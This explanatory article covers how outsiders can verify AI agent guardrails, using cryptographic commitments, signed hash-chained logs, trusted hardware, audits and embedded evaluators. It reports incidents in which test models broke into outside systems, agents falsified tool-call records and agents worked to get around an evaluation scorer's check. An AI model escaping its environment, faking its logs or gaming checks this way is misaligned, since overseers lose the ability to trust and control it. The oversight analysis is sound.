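# Verifiable constraints on AI agents and operator-run guardrails: what outsiders can check

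## Guardrails, commitments and attestations: the basic concepts

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so its output can trigger a payment, a message or a change to a file. The agent's operator is the person or company that deploys it and controls its configuration. Operators usually put guardrails around the model, which are rules or filters that restrict what it may say or do. They tell customers that these guardrails exist, but people outside the organisation normally cannot inspect them. Verifiable constraints are attempts to let an outsider, the verifier, check evidence about a rule or guardrail instead of taking the operator's word. The prover, usually the operator, produces that evidence. Most of the techniques come from cryptography and hardware security, and many are older than AI agents.

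### A purchasing agent with two rules

Take a small online shop that sells kitchenware and leaves its restocking to an agent, which a software company runs on the shop's behalf. Each night the agent reads the shop's order records, works out what is running low, writes to suppliers and places orders from the shop's account. The software company promises the shop two things:

- Rule A: the agent will never spend more than 500 euros without human approval.
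- Rule B: the agent will never pass customer addresses to third parties.

Rule A is a condition on one visible action. Each payment has an amount, and it either has an approval before the money moves or does not. If every payment must pass through one component (an enforcement point) before it can take effect, a check at that component is enough to enforce the rule.

Rule B concerns information, which can leave by many routes. Every night the agent reads the order records, which contain the addresses. An address could end up in an email to a supplier, the delivery-notes field of an order form, a web search or an uploaded file. It could also leave as a paraphrase ("the yellow house opposite the station"), which a postcode filter would not catch. The agent is allowed to read the records and to write to suppliers, but combining the two can break the rule. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI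 Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that handles such combinations by returning a labelled reference when the agent reads confidential data. If the agent later sends something derived from that data to an external recipient, the system counts it as a disclosure. The evidence covers only the routes that somebody declared beforehand, so a check for rule B can miss an address that leaves by any other route.

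### The parties and what they want

The software company is the operator. It wants the shop's trust, but it also wants to keep its prompts and filters private, because they are part of what it sells and because a filter is easier to evade once people can read it. Guardrails also add delay and expense to every request, so the operator always has a reason to skimp on them. The model provider, which trained the model the operator uses, wants to keep the model's weights (its learned numbers) secret.

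The shop is the user. Its money is at stake under rule A, and its duties to its customers are at stake under rule B. A supplier that sells to the agent is a counterparty. It has no contract with the operator, but it would like to know that a human approved an order for 800 euros' worth of pans before it ships them. It would also like to know the spending limit, which the shop would prefer to keep private because a supplier who knows it could price a bundle just under it, at 499 euros. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement may see more than these outsiders, and reports its findings to them. The people whose addresses rule B protects take no part in the transaction and depend on others to check that the rule is followed.

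The agent is not a party in this sense. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that an agent has no legal personhood and acts on authority delegated by a person or organisation. Agents often have no credentials of their own and share API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, so a record made under a shared key does not show which agent acted. The paper cites a figure of 45.6% of organisations running agents on shared keys.

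### Why a bare promise is worth little

Suppose that seven in ten operators keep rule B, and that all ten publish a promise to keep it. A shop that reads the promise still has a seven in ten chance of having picked a careful operator. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send, does not bind the sender, and cannot be checked by a third party. Documentation has the same weakness. Otsuka and colleagues note that model cards, the fact sheets that providers publish about their models, carry no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one on the card. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another.

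Asking the agent does not help. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things their set-up gives them no way to do, and agents that report an action as done ("Reminder set") when it was not. The purchasing agent may write that it will always ask before spending more than 500 euros, but it cannot keep that promise if nobody has connected it to a tool for asking.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rival states, calls a commitment credible when the adversary believes that the other side will uphold it. It distinguishes costly signals from what it calls foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of breaking the promise. In the shop example, the operator could send a costly signal by agreeing to pay 50,000 euros for every breach, which a careless operator would hesitate to do. For a foreclosure guarantee, the shop's bank could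 enforce the limit by asking the shop's owner to confirm anything above 500 euros. The operator then could not break rule A through that account even if it wanted to.

Foreclosure is much harder for rule B, unless the agent never sees the addresses. That leaves contracts and reputation. *Conditional Recall* (2025) summarises the economic literature on their weaknesses, which is that contracts are incomplete and costly to enforce, while reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players. Monitoring is difficult here because a customer who starts receiving junk mail cannot tell which of a dozen companies leaked the address, so an operator that leaks it has little risk of a penalty or a damaged reputation. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how advanced AI systems could make believable promises to one another, adds that a good record when the stakes are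 low is weak evidence of good conduct when they are high. The essay presents simple automatic mechanisms more favourably, because outsiders can see how they work, but expresses doubt that they can represent most of the contracts people would want. This fits the two rules fairly well, since a spending cap is easy to automate, unlike a ban on leaking addresses.

Verifiable evidence does not replace penalties or reputation. It makes some breaches detectable, and without detection a penalty clause has little to work on.

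### Four claims that an outsider might want shown

"Verified" is a loose word, and operators can use it for quite different things. At least four claims are worth keeping apart.

| Claim | In the shop's case | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator fixed the rule at a given time | The policy file of 1 March contained the 500-euro limit | The operator never loaded that file |
| This program or model ran | The published version of the spending check was running on the server | The payment went around the check |
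| The program applied the rule to this action | The check examined tonight's order for 480 euros and allowed it | The agent placed a second order for 480 euros an hour later |
| The result was acceptable | The shop got goods it needed at a fair price, and no address leaked | Somebody has to judge this, and may judge badly |

Evidence for one row is not enough to establish the next. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising and recording what agents do, lists what a verifier needs to check afterwards that a rule governed a particular action: the policy, the action, the phase in which the decision was made, the audit record and the signer. A screenshot of the policy page supplies at most the policy.

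The last row differs in kind from the other three. The repeated 480-euro order complies with rule A if the rule limits single payments, but breaks it if the rule limits an evening's total spending. Cryptography cannot determine which meaning the shop intended. Knowing exactly which agent is running also does not settle how it will behave, because the same weights can produce different outputs on the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues stress. Technical proposals mostly address the earlier rows. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), for example, has separate mechanisms for certifying an agent's capabilities, checking that an output is authentic and keeping a ledger of interactions, but none of them tests whether the outcome was good.

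### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. NIST's US federal *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) says that approved hash functions should be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, and collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. A digest can therefore serve as a fingerprint of a file. The digest changes if the operator changes 500 to 5000 in the policy file or just adds a space, so a verifier needs the exact file, not just the same wording.

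A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. To sign a message, software typically hashes it and computes the signature from the resulting digest and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message, and can prove this to a third party. If the operator signs a record saying "480 euros, below the limit, no approval needed", the shop can take that record to court, and the operator will have trouble disowning it.

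*Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a valid signature does not show that the claims in a record are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. Signatures can also become less secure over time, which matters for records that somebody may want to rely on in twenty years. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand attacks by a large quantum computer. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two newer standards that are designed to withstand them, both approved by the US Secretary of Commerce in August 2024.

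The verifier also needs to know whose key signed the evidence. As NIST points out, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Putting the public key inside the evidence does not help, because a forger would do the same. The usual remedy is a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certification authority that a given public key belongs to a given subject. If the verifier does not know that authority's key either, it needs a second certificate for that key from another authority, and so on until the chain reaches a key the verifier already holds. Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008) explain in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* that these chains are needed because users start out with only a limited number of assured keys.

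Nothing in the chain authenticates its last key, so relying on the chain means assuming that this key is genuine. This is an example of a trust assumption, something that must be true for the evidence to support a claim but that the evidence does not show. The links between keys can also be weak, because although an authority may use a challenge to test whether the subject holds the private key, the standard also lets it rely on the subject's own assertion.

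### Commitment schemes

"Commitment" has a narrower meaning in cryptography than in the game theory above. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares a commitment scheme to a locked, opaque box. The sender puts a message in the box and gives the box to the receiver. The receiver cannot see inside, and the sender can no longer change the message. Later the sender supplies the key.

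The most common practical version uses a hash function. The operator draws a long random value $r$, computes

$$C = \mathrm{Hash}(\text{policy}, r)$$

and publishes $C$. To open the commitment, it gives the auditor the policy and $r$, and the auditor recomputes the hash and compares. Two properties make this useful:

- Binding: nobody can feasibly find two different policies, each with a random value of its own, that both produce $C$.
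- Hiding: $C$ gives away nothing useful about the policy. In the formal test an adversary names two policies, receives a commitment to one of them picked at random, and must guess which. The scheme is hiding if no feasible adversary does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The random value is needed for hiding. *Theory and Practice of Secret Commitment* (Halevi, 1997) explains that without it, when there are few possible messages, the receiver can hash each candidate and eliminate those that do not match. Rule A is easy to guess. A supplier who suspects the sentence "never spend more than N euros without human approval" can try every N up to 10,000 on a laptop in well under a second, find 500, and start pricing at 499. With a 256-bit random value in the hash, the supplier would have to guess that value as well.

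The protection this gives depends on $\lambda$, the length in bits of both the random value and the hash, and on $q$, the number of hashes the adversary computes. Rotem shows that the adversary wins the guessing test with probability at most $1/2 + q/(2^\lambda - q)$ and breaks binding with probability at most $(q^2+1)/2^\lambda$. For $\lambda = 256$ and $q = 2^{80}$, the adversary's advantage over random guessing is at most about $2^{-176}$, and its chance of breaking binding is at most about $2^{-96}$. The proof treats the hash function as truly random, which no real hash function is, so these bounds are heuristic and not guaranteed in practice.

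No commitment scheme can be both hiding and binding against an adversary with unlimited computing power, so the designer has to choose which property to guarantee unconditionally. An operator that expects to open its commitments within a year, but wants any unopened ones to stay secret permanently, might prefer a scheme such as Pedersen's, which hides perfectly but binds only as long as the discrete logarithm problem remains hard to solve.

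A commitment doesn't show when it was made. Halevi describes the standard fix, in which a server certifies when $C$ arrived without seeing the document. Binding also doesn't stop an operator from making separate commitments to limits of 500 and 5000 euros and later opening whichever suits it. Outsiders therefore need assurance that they all saw the same $C$. Tamper-evident logs, in which later deletion or alteration of an entry is detectable, help provide this. Even then, $C$ fixes only a text, so the operator can commit to rule A, publish the value and open it honestly a year later, having run the agent without any limit all along.

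### What trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs are for

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor or server, meant to protect running code even from the machine's owner. An operator can use one to show outsiders that a particular program ran on its computer, which they cannot inspect. The TEE produces a remote attestation, a signed statement that identifies the running code by its hash (the measurement) and often also identifies the code's output. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a publicly known guardrail program wraps the operator's private agent, and each response comes with an attestation that it passed through that program. The shop could then check that tonight's order went through the published spending check while the operator kept the agent secret, but the shop would have to trust the hardware and its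 maker.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The purchasing agent's operator could prove to the supplier that an order satisfies the policy inside $C$ without disclosing the limit. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes roughly this approach for agents in general, which is to write the policy as a logical condition, translate the condition into equations over polynomials, and attach to each action a short proof that the equations hold. The verifier then doesn't need to trust the agent or repeat its computation. The method suits Rule A because "the amount is at most 500 or a valid approval exists" is already a logical condition. Rule B would first need a formal definition of passing on an address, which is hard to write because a phrase like "the yellow house opposite the station"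 can identify an address without stating it.

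## Guardrails run by the operator, and what outsiders can learn about them

An operator can start protecting rule B without a formal definition of "passing on an address". It can tell the model to follow the rule, filter outgoing mail and have somebody read the logs. This is roughly how operators protect such rules today. The operator, or a company it pays, can change any of these controls at any time. The controls differ in who can change them and whether anyone else would notice.

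### From the system prompt to the monitor

A request first meets the system prompt, the text that an operator places ahead of every conversation. Rule A could be one sentence in it. Anyone at the software company with write access can edit that sentence in seconds, and the only trace is an entry in the company's own version history, if it keeps one. The model may also fail to follow the sentence, but the prompt can still matter a great deal. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that on a set of difficult hacking exercises, a model's tendency to break into the surrounding infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the system prompt and harness of the public ChatGPT product. A harness is the software that passes messages and tool calls between a model and its surroundings. An outsider normally cannot see which prompt and harness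 a given run used.

The next guardrail is the input classifier, usually a smaller model that scores incoming text and blocks it if the score is above some threshold. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes classifiers that run in real time on the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's public models to block uses such as malware development. The purchasing agent might have two input classifiers, one run by the model provider and one by the software company, and each company controls only its own. Either company can raise its threshold by changing one number in a configuration file. Users could notice that the model refuses less often, but only if they send the kind of request the classifier is meant to block.

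A classifier can also run on most routes to a model and be missing from one. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The public found out because Anthropic disclosed it in an August 2026 risk report.

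Tool permissions determine which tools the agent can call and which calls have to wait for a person's approval. The customer can often change these settings too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, describes HubSpot's Breeze, where customers choose whether an action needs approval. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. With such a product, a shop employee who is tired of confirming orders could turn off rule A, and the software company could truthfully say that approval was on when it delivered the agent. There is a better record of permissions when another company grants them. For example, if the shop's bank gave the agent an access key with a spending limit, the bank has its own record of every change to that limit.

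A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. Infrastructure engineers, who may work for one of the operator's contractors, control it. A change to the sandbox appears in the network configuration and later in the traffic logs, but someone has to look for it there.

The output classifier checks what the model has produced before a person receives it or a tool call runs. In August 2026 Anthropic added one to its testing environments that checks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it cancels the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. For rule B, a similar filter could scan each email for anything resembling an address. The people who control the input classifier also control the output classifier. It creates a record when it blocks something, but the supplier can't tell an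 email that passed the filter from one that never went through it.

Monitoring means checking records of what the agent did, either live or afterwards. The monitor may be a program, another model or a person reading a sample, and some monitors also cover the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The security team can change how much the monitor covers. Coverage can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it, when somebody starts a new kind of job and doesn't connect the monitor to it. Only someone who expected logs from that job would notice that they were missing. Customers usually see less than the operator does. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 10 give users a detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reaches a limit.

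### Checks inside a single process

An operator can automate the job of noticing changes. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a system for agents that work across organisations, with a checking program of about 350 lines that runs outside the agent's model. Just before the model runs, the program compares three things with values recorded at set-up:

- the model
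- the code behind an approved tool, which it identifies by module and function name
- a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt

If any of them differs, the program refuses the request.

Nguyen and Husain tested this against simulated attacks, each in five wordings on five models with three repetitions. Without any defence, swapping the model succeeded every time because the replacement did the job, while replacing the system prompt failed only 27% of the time, when the model refused to comply. With the checks on, both attacks failed every time. The whole system, which also checks identities and permissions, added about 174 microseconds per request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92% against 91%). It made no difference to prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in data the agent reads, because that attack leaves the model, the tools and the system prompt unchanged.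 About half of those attempts still worked.

In the simulation, all of the organisations run in one process, and the same program takes the hash, compares it with the approved value and acts on the result. Nguyen and Husain write that a signature "would add nothing here" because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. Suppose the software company ran these checks and sent the shop a signed "match" every night. An employee who can change the prompt can probably also change the approved hash stored beside it, or replace the comparison with a line that always returns "match". The shop would receive the same signed messages as before. The check still helps the company itself, because it catches careless edits and intruders who can change the prompt but not the checker.

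The software package that Nguyen and Husain released instead lets the receiving organisation make the comparison. The calling organisation can write the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's signed identity token. Each request then has to carry a signed report of what the agent is running, which the receiver compares with the token. A supplier could use this to notice that the purchasing agent's prompt no longer matches the registered one. However, the report comes from the computer that hosts the agent, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the receiver cannot detect a false report from a compromised host. The receiver also cannot detect one from a host whose owner is dishonest, which is the case the shop is worried about. The attack figures come from the simulation, so they are not measurements of the package.

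### Why operators should run guardrails anyway

The operator has context that nobody else has. A supplier sees only the orders it receives, while the software company has all of the agent's orders, the stock figures and the agent's reasoning. Without that context, some harmful requests look exactly like legitimate ones. In one attack that Nguyen and Husain tested, a single request collects private records from two university offices to build a profile of someone. An honest task that involves two offices looks the same, and no rule could block the attack without blocking the honest work, so Nguyen and Husain had the system flag these requests for a person to review.

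The operator can also step in before the damage happens, whereas proof that a payment broke rule A doesn't bring the money back. A filter in the operator's software can cancel the payment, and a member of staff can shut the agent down.

Operators can also correct their own guardrails quickly. When Anthropic found signs on 23 July 2026 that its models might have reached the internet during tests, it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Smaller mistakes can be urgent too. If a new safety filter blocks every order that contains the word "knife", a kitchenware shop wants it fixed before the evening's run. A rule that outsiders verify takes longer to change, because every verifier needs the new version and probably an explanation of the change.

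Secrecy may be the hardest of these advantages to give up, because capable agents can study a published check and try to evade it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks with a public paper and public code. Some agents obtained both and worked out that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. Many already had the correct answer by cheating, so they put a great deal more effort into getting around this second check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check, so the effort gained them nothing. An operator that publishes its address filter should expect both agents and people to look for ways around it.

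The context is often split between companies, which weakens the argument from context. Staufer and colleagues point out that, for products such as Breeze, the platform cannot foresee every use and the business deploying the agent cannot inspect the underlying model. In the shop's case, the model provider knows the model, the software company knows the tools, and only the shop knows whether "500 euros" meant per payment or per evening.

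The other three arguments seem to me to be good reasons for the operator to run the guardrails. But they don't help an outsider find out whether the guardrails are running, because an operator that had switched its filter off could sincerely make the same arguments.

### What operators publish

Most people outside a company can consult only its published documents. Staufer and colleagues collected these for 30 agents, as they stood on 31 December 2025, including 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public material and correspondence with the developers, but did not test the agents themselves. The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact.

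| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety document (system card) about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| Sandboxing or similar isolation documented | 9 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The shortage of these cards matters because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, which a document about the model doesn't cover. Documentation for business platforms mostly covers compliance and data security, and for 7 of the 13 it describes guardrails customers can set up but no sandboxing. Documentation for half of the 30 agents refers to a general safety framework, which sets out what a company intends to do.

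A blank entry means Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, but the guardrail may well exist anyway. A large customer may get more information under a confidentiality agreement. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, though, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Even a complete entry is the company's description of itself, and a reader cannot connect it to what happened to a particular request. Outsiders can check one feature in the index on every action. ChatGPT Agent signs each web request it sends, so a website can use a published key to confirm that the request came from that product. The signature does not show which guardrails the request passed.

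### Controls that were not in force

OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the most thorough safety reporting in the index. In July 2026, both disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In both cases, the controls in force were weaker than a reader of the companies' documents would have assumed.

OpenAI had left some safeguards off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The production system prompts, harnesses, safety classifiers and automatic reviews did not apply in the test environment. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The remaining control was isolation from the internet, which OpenAI wrongly believed was working. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than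 a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly. On 16 July it attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but did not know whose model was behind it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The company made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled an earlier security incident at the start of July did not know how significant this was.

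Anthropic's case involved a simple misconfiguration. Its test prompt stated that the model had no internet access, and Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, both believed this, but the machines did have access. The earliest incidents date from April. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. Anthropic later wrote that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, and that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A follow-up letter to the company, posted on the website of the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, stated that nothing in Anthropic's response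 suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Better evidence about the individual guardrails might not have exposed either problem. If Anthropic had published a hash of its test prompt, the hash would have matched even though the prompt contained a false statement about the network. Proof that OpenAI's classifiers were running on ChatGPT would have been correct but irrelevant to the tests. An outsider also needs to know which runs a control covers and whether the environment matches its description. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it can't.

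### Investigations by invitation

Finding that sort of gap usually takes people with access inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report their findings and the conditions under which they worked. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits, spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly 400,000 dollars, for the analysis.

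OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the investigators did not try to answer the shop's question of whether the guardrails work. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms, and they said they knew of no important redactions beyond those they had marked.

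According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches through the training data. Wijk and colleagues got the interviews and most of the transcripts. They could not run the main model, and their remit did not cover the behaviour's origins in training.

They also had to decide how far to trust the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, they found tool calls that agents had falsified, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Signing the transcripts would not have helped, because these entries were false from the start. To test for missing records, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced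 each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. They did much of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

### Evaluators inside the company

An invited investigation starts after something has gone wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, but some of the most serious risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures,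 such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it evaluates AI models and has been preparing for this role. But the Hugging Face incident supports its point, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

By the end of November the two pledges had led to different arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR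 can dispute in public without revealing the withheld text. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the choice of partners good but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.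 He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy a weaker commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research organised its assessment around specific claims, for example that models have not attempted to subvert their developer during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this format, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and then report publicly. This gives readers specific claims to hold the company to. Apollo also warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

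The evaluators' independence is the other weak point. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but the companies still choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms with them. CNA cites a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. These arrangements also exist only at companies that develop the most advanced models. The kitchenware shop's software company has no outside evaluators such as METR, and neither pledge would provide them.

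### Audits and records required by law

A law can require a company to give outsiders access. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, but only from 2028, so as of December 2026 outsiders cannot yet read an audit report produced under it.

The EU AI Act instead requires records. High-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12), and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An agent that reorders frying pans would probably fall into neither group. Where the duties apply, authorities can request the logs, but customers and counterparties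 have no general right to see them, and Article 12 does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

### What auditors can judge, and for how long it holds

An auditor can judge whether a rule makes sense, which no proof about running code can settle. At the software company, an auditor could read a few hundred of the agent's emails and notice "the yellow house opposite the station". They could ask the shop's owner what the 500-euro limit was for, and find out whether anyone reads the alerts at the weekend. At OpenAI, the warning signs from May had not reached the right people, and an auditor can find this kind of problem by talking to staff and reading internal messages. Expert judgement can also fail. Anthropic conceded in a later assessment of its incidents that its own pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe.

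An auditor's findings cover a limited period and usually only a sample of the agent's actions. Suppose the agent places 3,000 orders in a year, three of them bypass the spending check, and the auditor examines 100 orders at random. The sample has about a 90% chance of missing all three. A larger sample reduces that chance, but the operator can still change the system prompt after the auditor leaves. Anthropic's August risk report covered the period up to 15 July, so its information was already a month old on the day it came out. An auditor can narrow this gap by approving one exact version of the guardrail's code and publishing its hash, provided the operator can then show that it is running that version.

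## Signed commitments and tamper-evident logs

If an operator publishes hashes of its policy and of the records of what its agent did, it can no longer rewrite them without risking discovery. This takes no special hardware and very little computing. But the hashes protect only what someone, usually the operator, wrote down.

### From the commitment to the dispute

Suppose that on 1 March the software company puts both rules into a policy file. It commits to the file with a random value $r$ and sends the commitment $C$ to a public log that another organisation runs. That organisation adds $C$ to the log and returns a signed, dated receipt.

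From then on, the company's software writes and signs a record of everything the agent does. Each record contains:

- a number that rises by one each time
- the time
- the action, for example an order for pans at 800 euros
- a reference to the human approval, if there was one
- $C$, to identify the policy in force
- the hash of the previous record

On 14 June the agent orders those pans without approval. The shop complains, and the company replies that the limit has been 1,000 euros since March. The shop asks the company to open the commitment. Because the commitment is binding, the company cannot open it with a file that sets a 1,000-euro limit. If the company hands over the real file and $r$, an arbitrator can recompute $C$, check the date on the receipt and the signature on the June record, and see an 800-euro order with an empty approval field.

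Even if the company has registered several commitments, naming $C$ in each record stops it from choosing between them afterwards.

The company could still refuse to open $C$, and an unopened commitment proves almost nothing. The contract should therefore treat a refusal as a breach, or require the company to leave the file and $r$ with a third party at the start.

Suppose the company changes 800 to 480 in the June record before anyone asks for it. The signature doesn't prevent this, because the company has the signing key and can sign the new version. An outsider can catch the change only if they already have the original record or a hash that depends on it.

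| What the company might do | Would the commitment and records expose it? |
|---|---|
| Claim in June that the March limit was 1,000 euros | Yes, because no such file opens $C$ |
| Change or delete a record later | Yes, if an outsider holds a hash that depends on the original |
| Write 480 on the night the agent pays 800 | No, but the bank statement would |
| Enter an approval that nobody gave | No, unless approvers sign with their own keys |
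| Name $C$ in every record but never load the policy | No |
| Make no record of an order | No |

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a log of four records, $R_1$ is an order for knives at 480 euros, $R_2$ tea towels at 120, $R_3$ pans at 800 and $R_4$ whisks at 60. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so the records form a hash chain. If the company edits $R_3$, the hash inside $R_4$ no longer matches. The company can repair that by rewriting $R_4$, but then the hash of $R_4$ changes. If the company had already emailed the original hash of $R_4$ to the shop, the shop can tell that something in the chain is different. The shop needs to keep the latest hash, because a chain with its newest records cut off still looks valid.

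Chains take little computing time to run. Ziling Zhou built a ledger of this kind for agents in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. On a laptop, adding a record took about 0.45 milliseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 records took 3.5 seconds. Chains are harder to share without exposing other records. To confirm that $R_1$ is in the log, a knife supplier has to follow the chain from $R_1$ to the last hash, which means receiving every later record and seeing what the shop pays the supplier's competitors.

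A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs:

$$a = H(R_1), \quad b = H(R_2), \quad c = H(R_3), \quad d = H(R_4)$$

$$p = H(a, b), \quad q = H(c, d), \quad \text{root} = H(p, q)$$

The company signs the root and gives it to everyone. An inclusion proof shows that one record is under that root. For the pans order, the proof consists of $d$ and $p$. The pan supplier already has $R_3$, so it computes $c$, combines it with $d$ to get $q$, combines $p$ with $q$, and compares the result with the signed root. It never sees the other three orders. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a year's 3,000 orders need at most 12 hashes and a million need 20.

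The supplier receives $d$, the hash of somebody else's order, and could find the order by guessing unless the company adds a fresh random value to each record, as it did for the policy. Zhou's ledger stores plain hashes of inputs and outputs, so someone could guess a short or predictable message in the same way.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains the whole of an older one, in the same order. Say the company signs a root on Monday after three orders and another on Tuesday after four. Monday's root is $H(p, c)$, because $c$ has nothing to pair with yet. On Tuesday the company sends the shop $p$, $c$ and $d$. The shop checks that $H(p, c)$ equals Monday's root and that $H(p, H(c, d))$ equals Tuesday's. If the company changed the pans order to 480 euros overnight, $c$ is different, and the company cannot feasibly find values that fit both roots. The shop doesn't need to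 reread old orders for this check, so it only has to store one root.

### Different logs for different people

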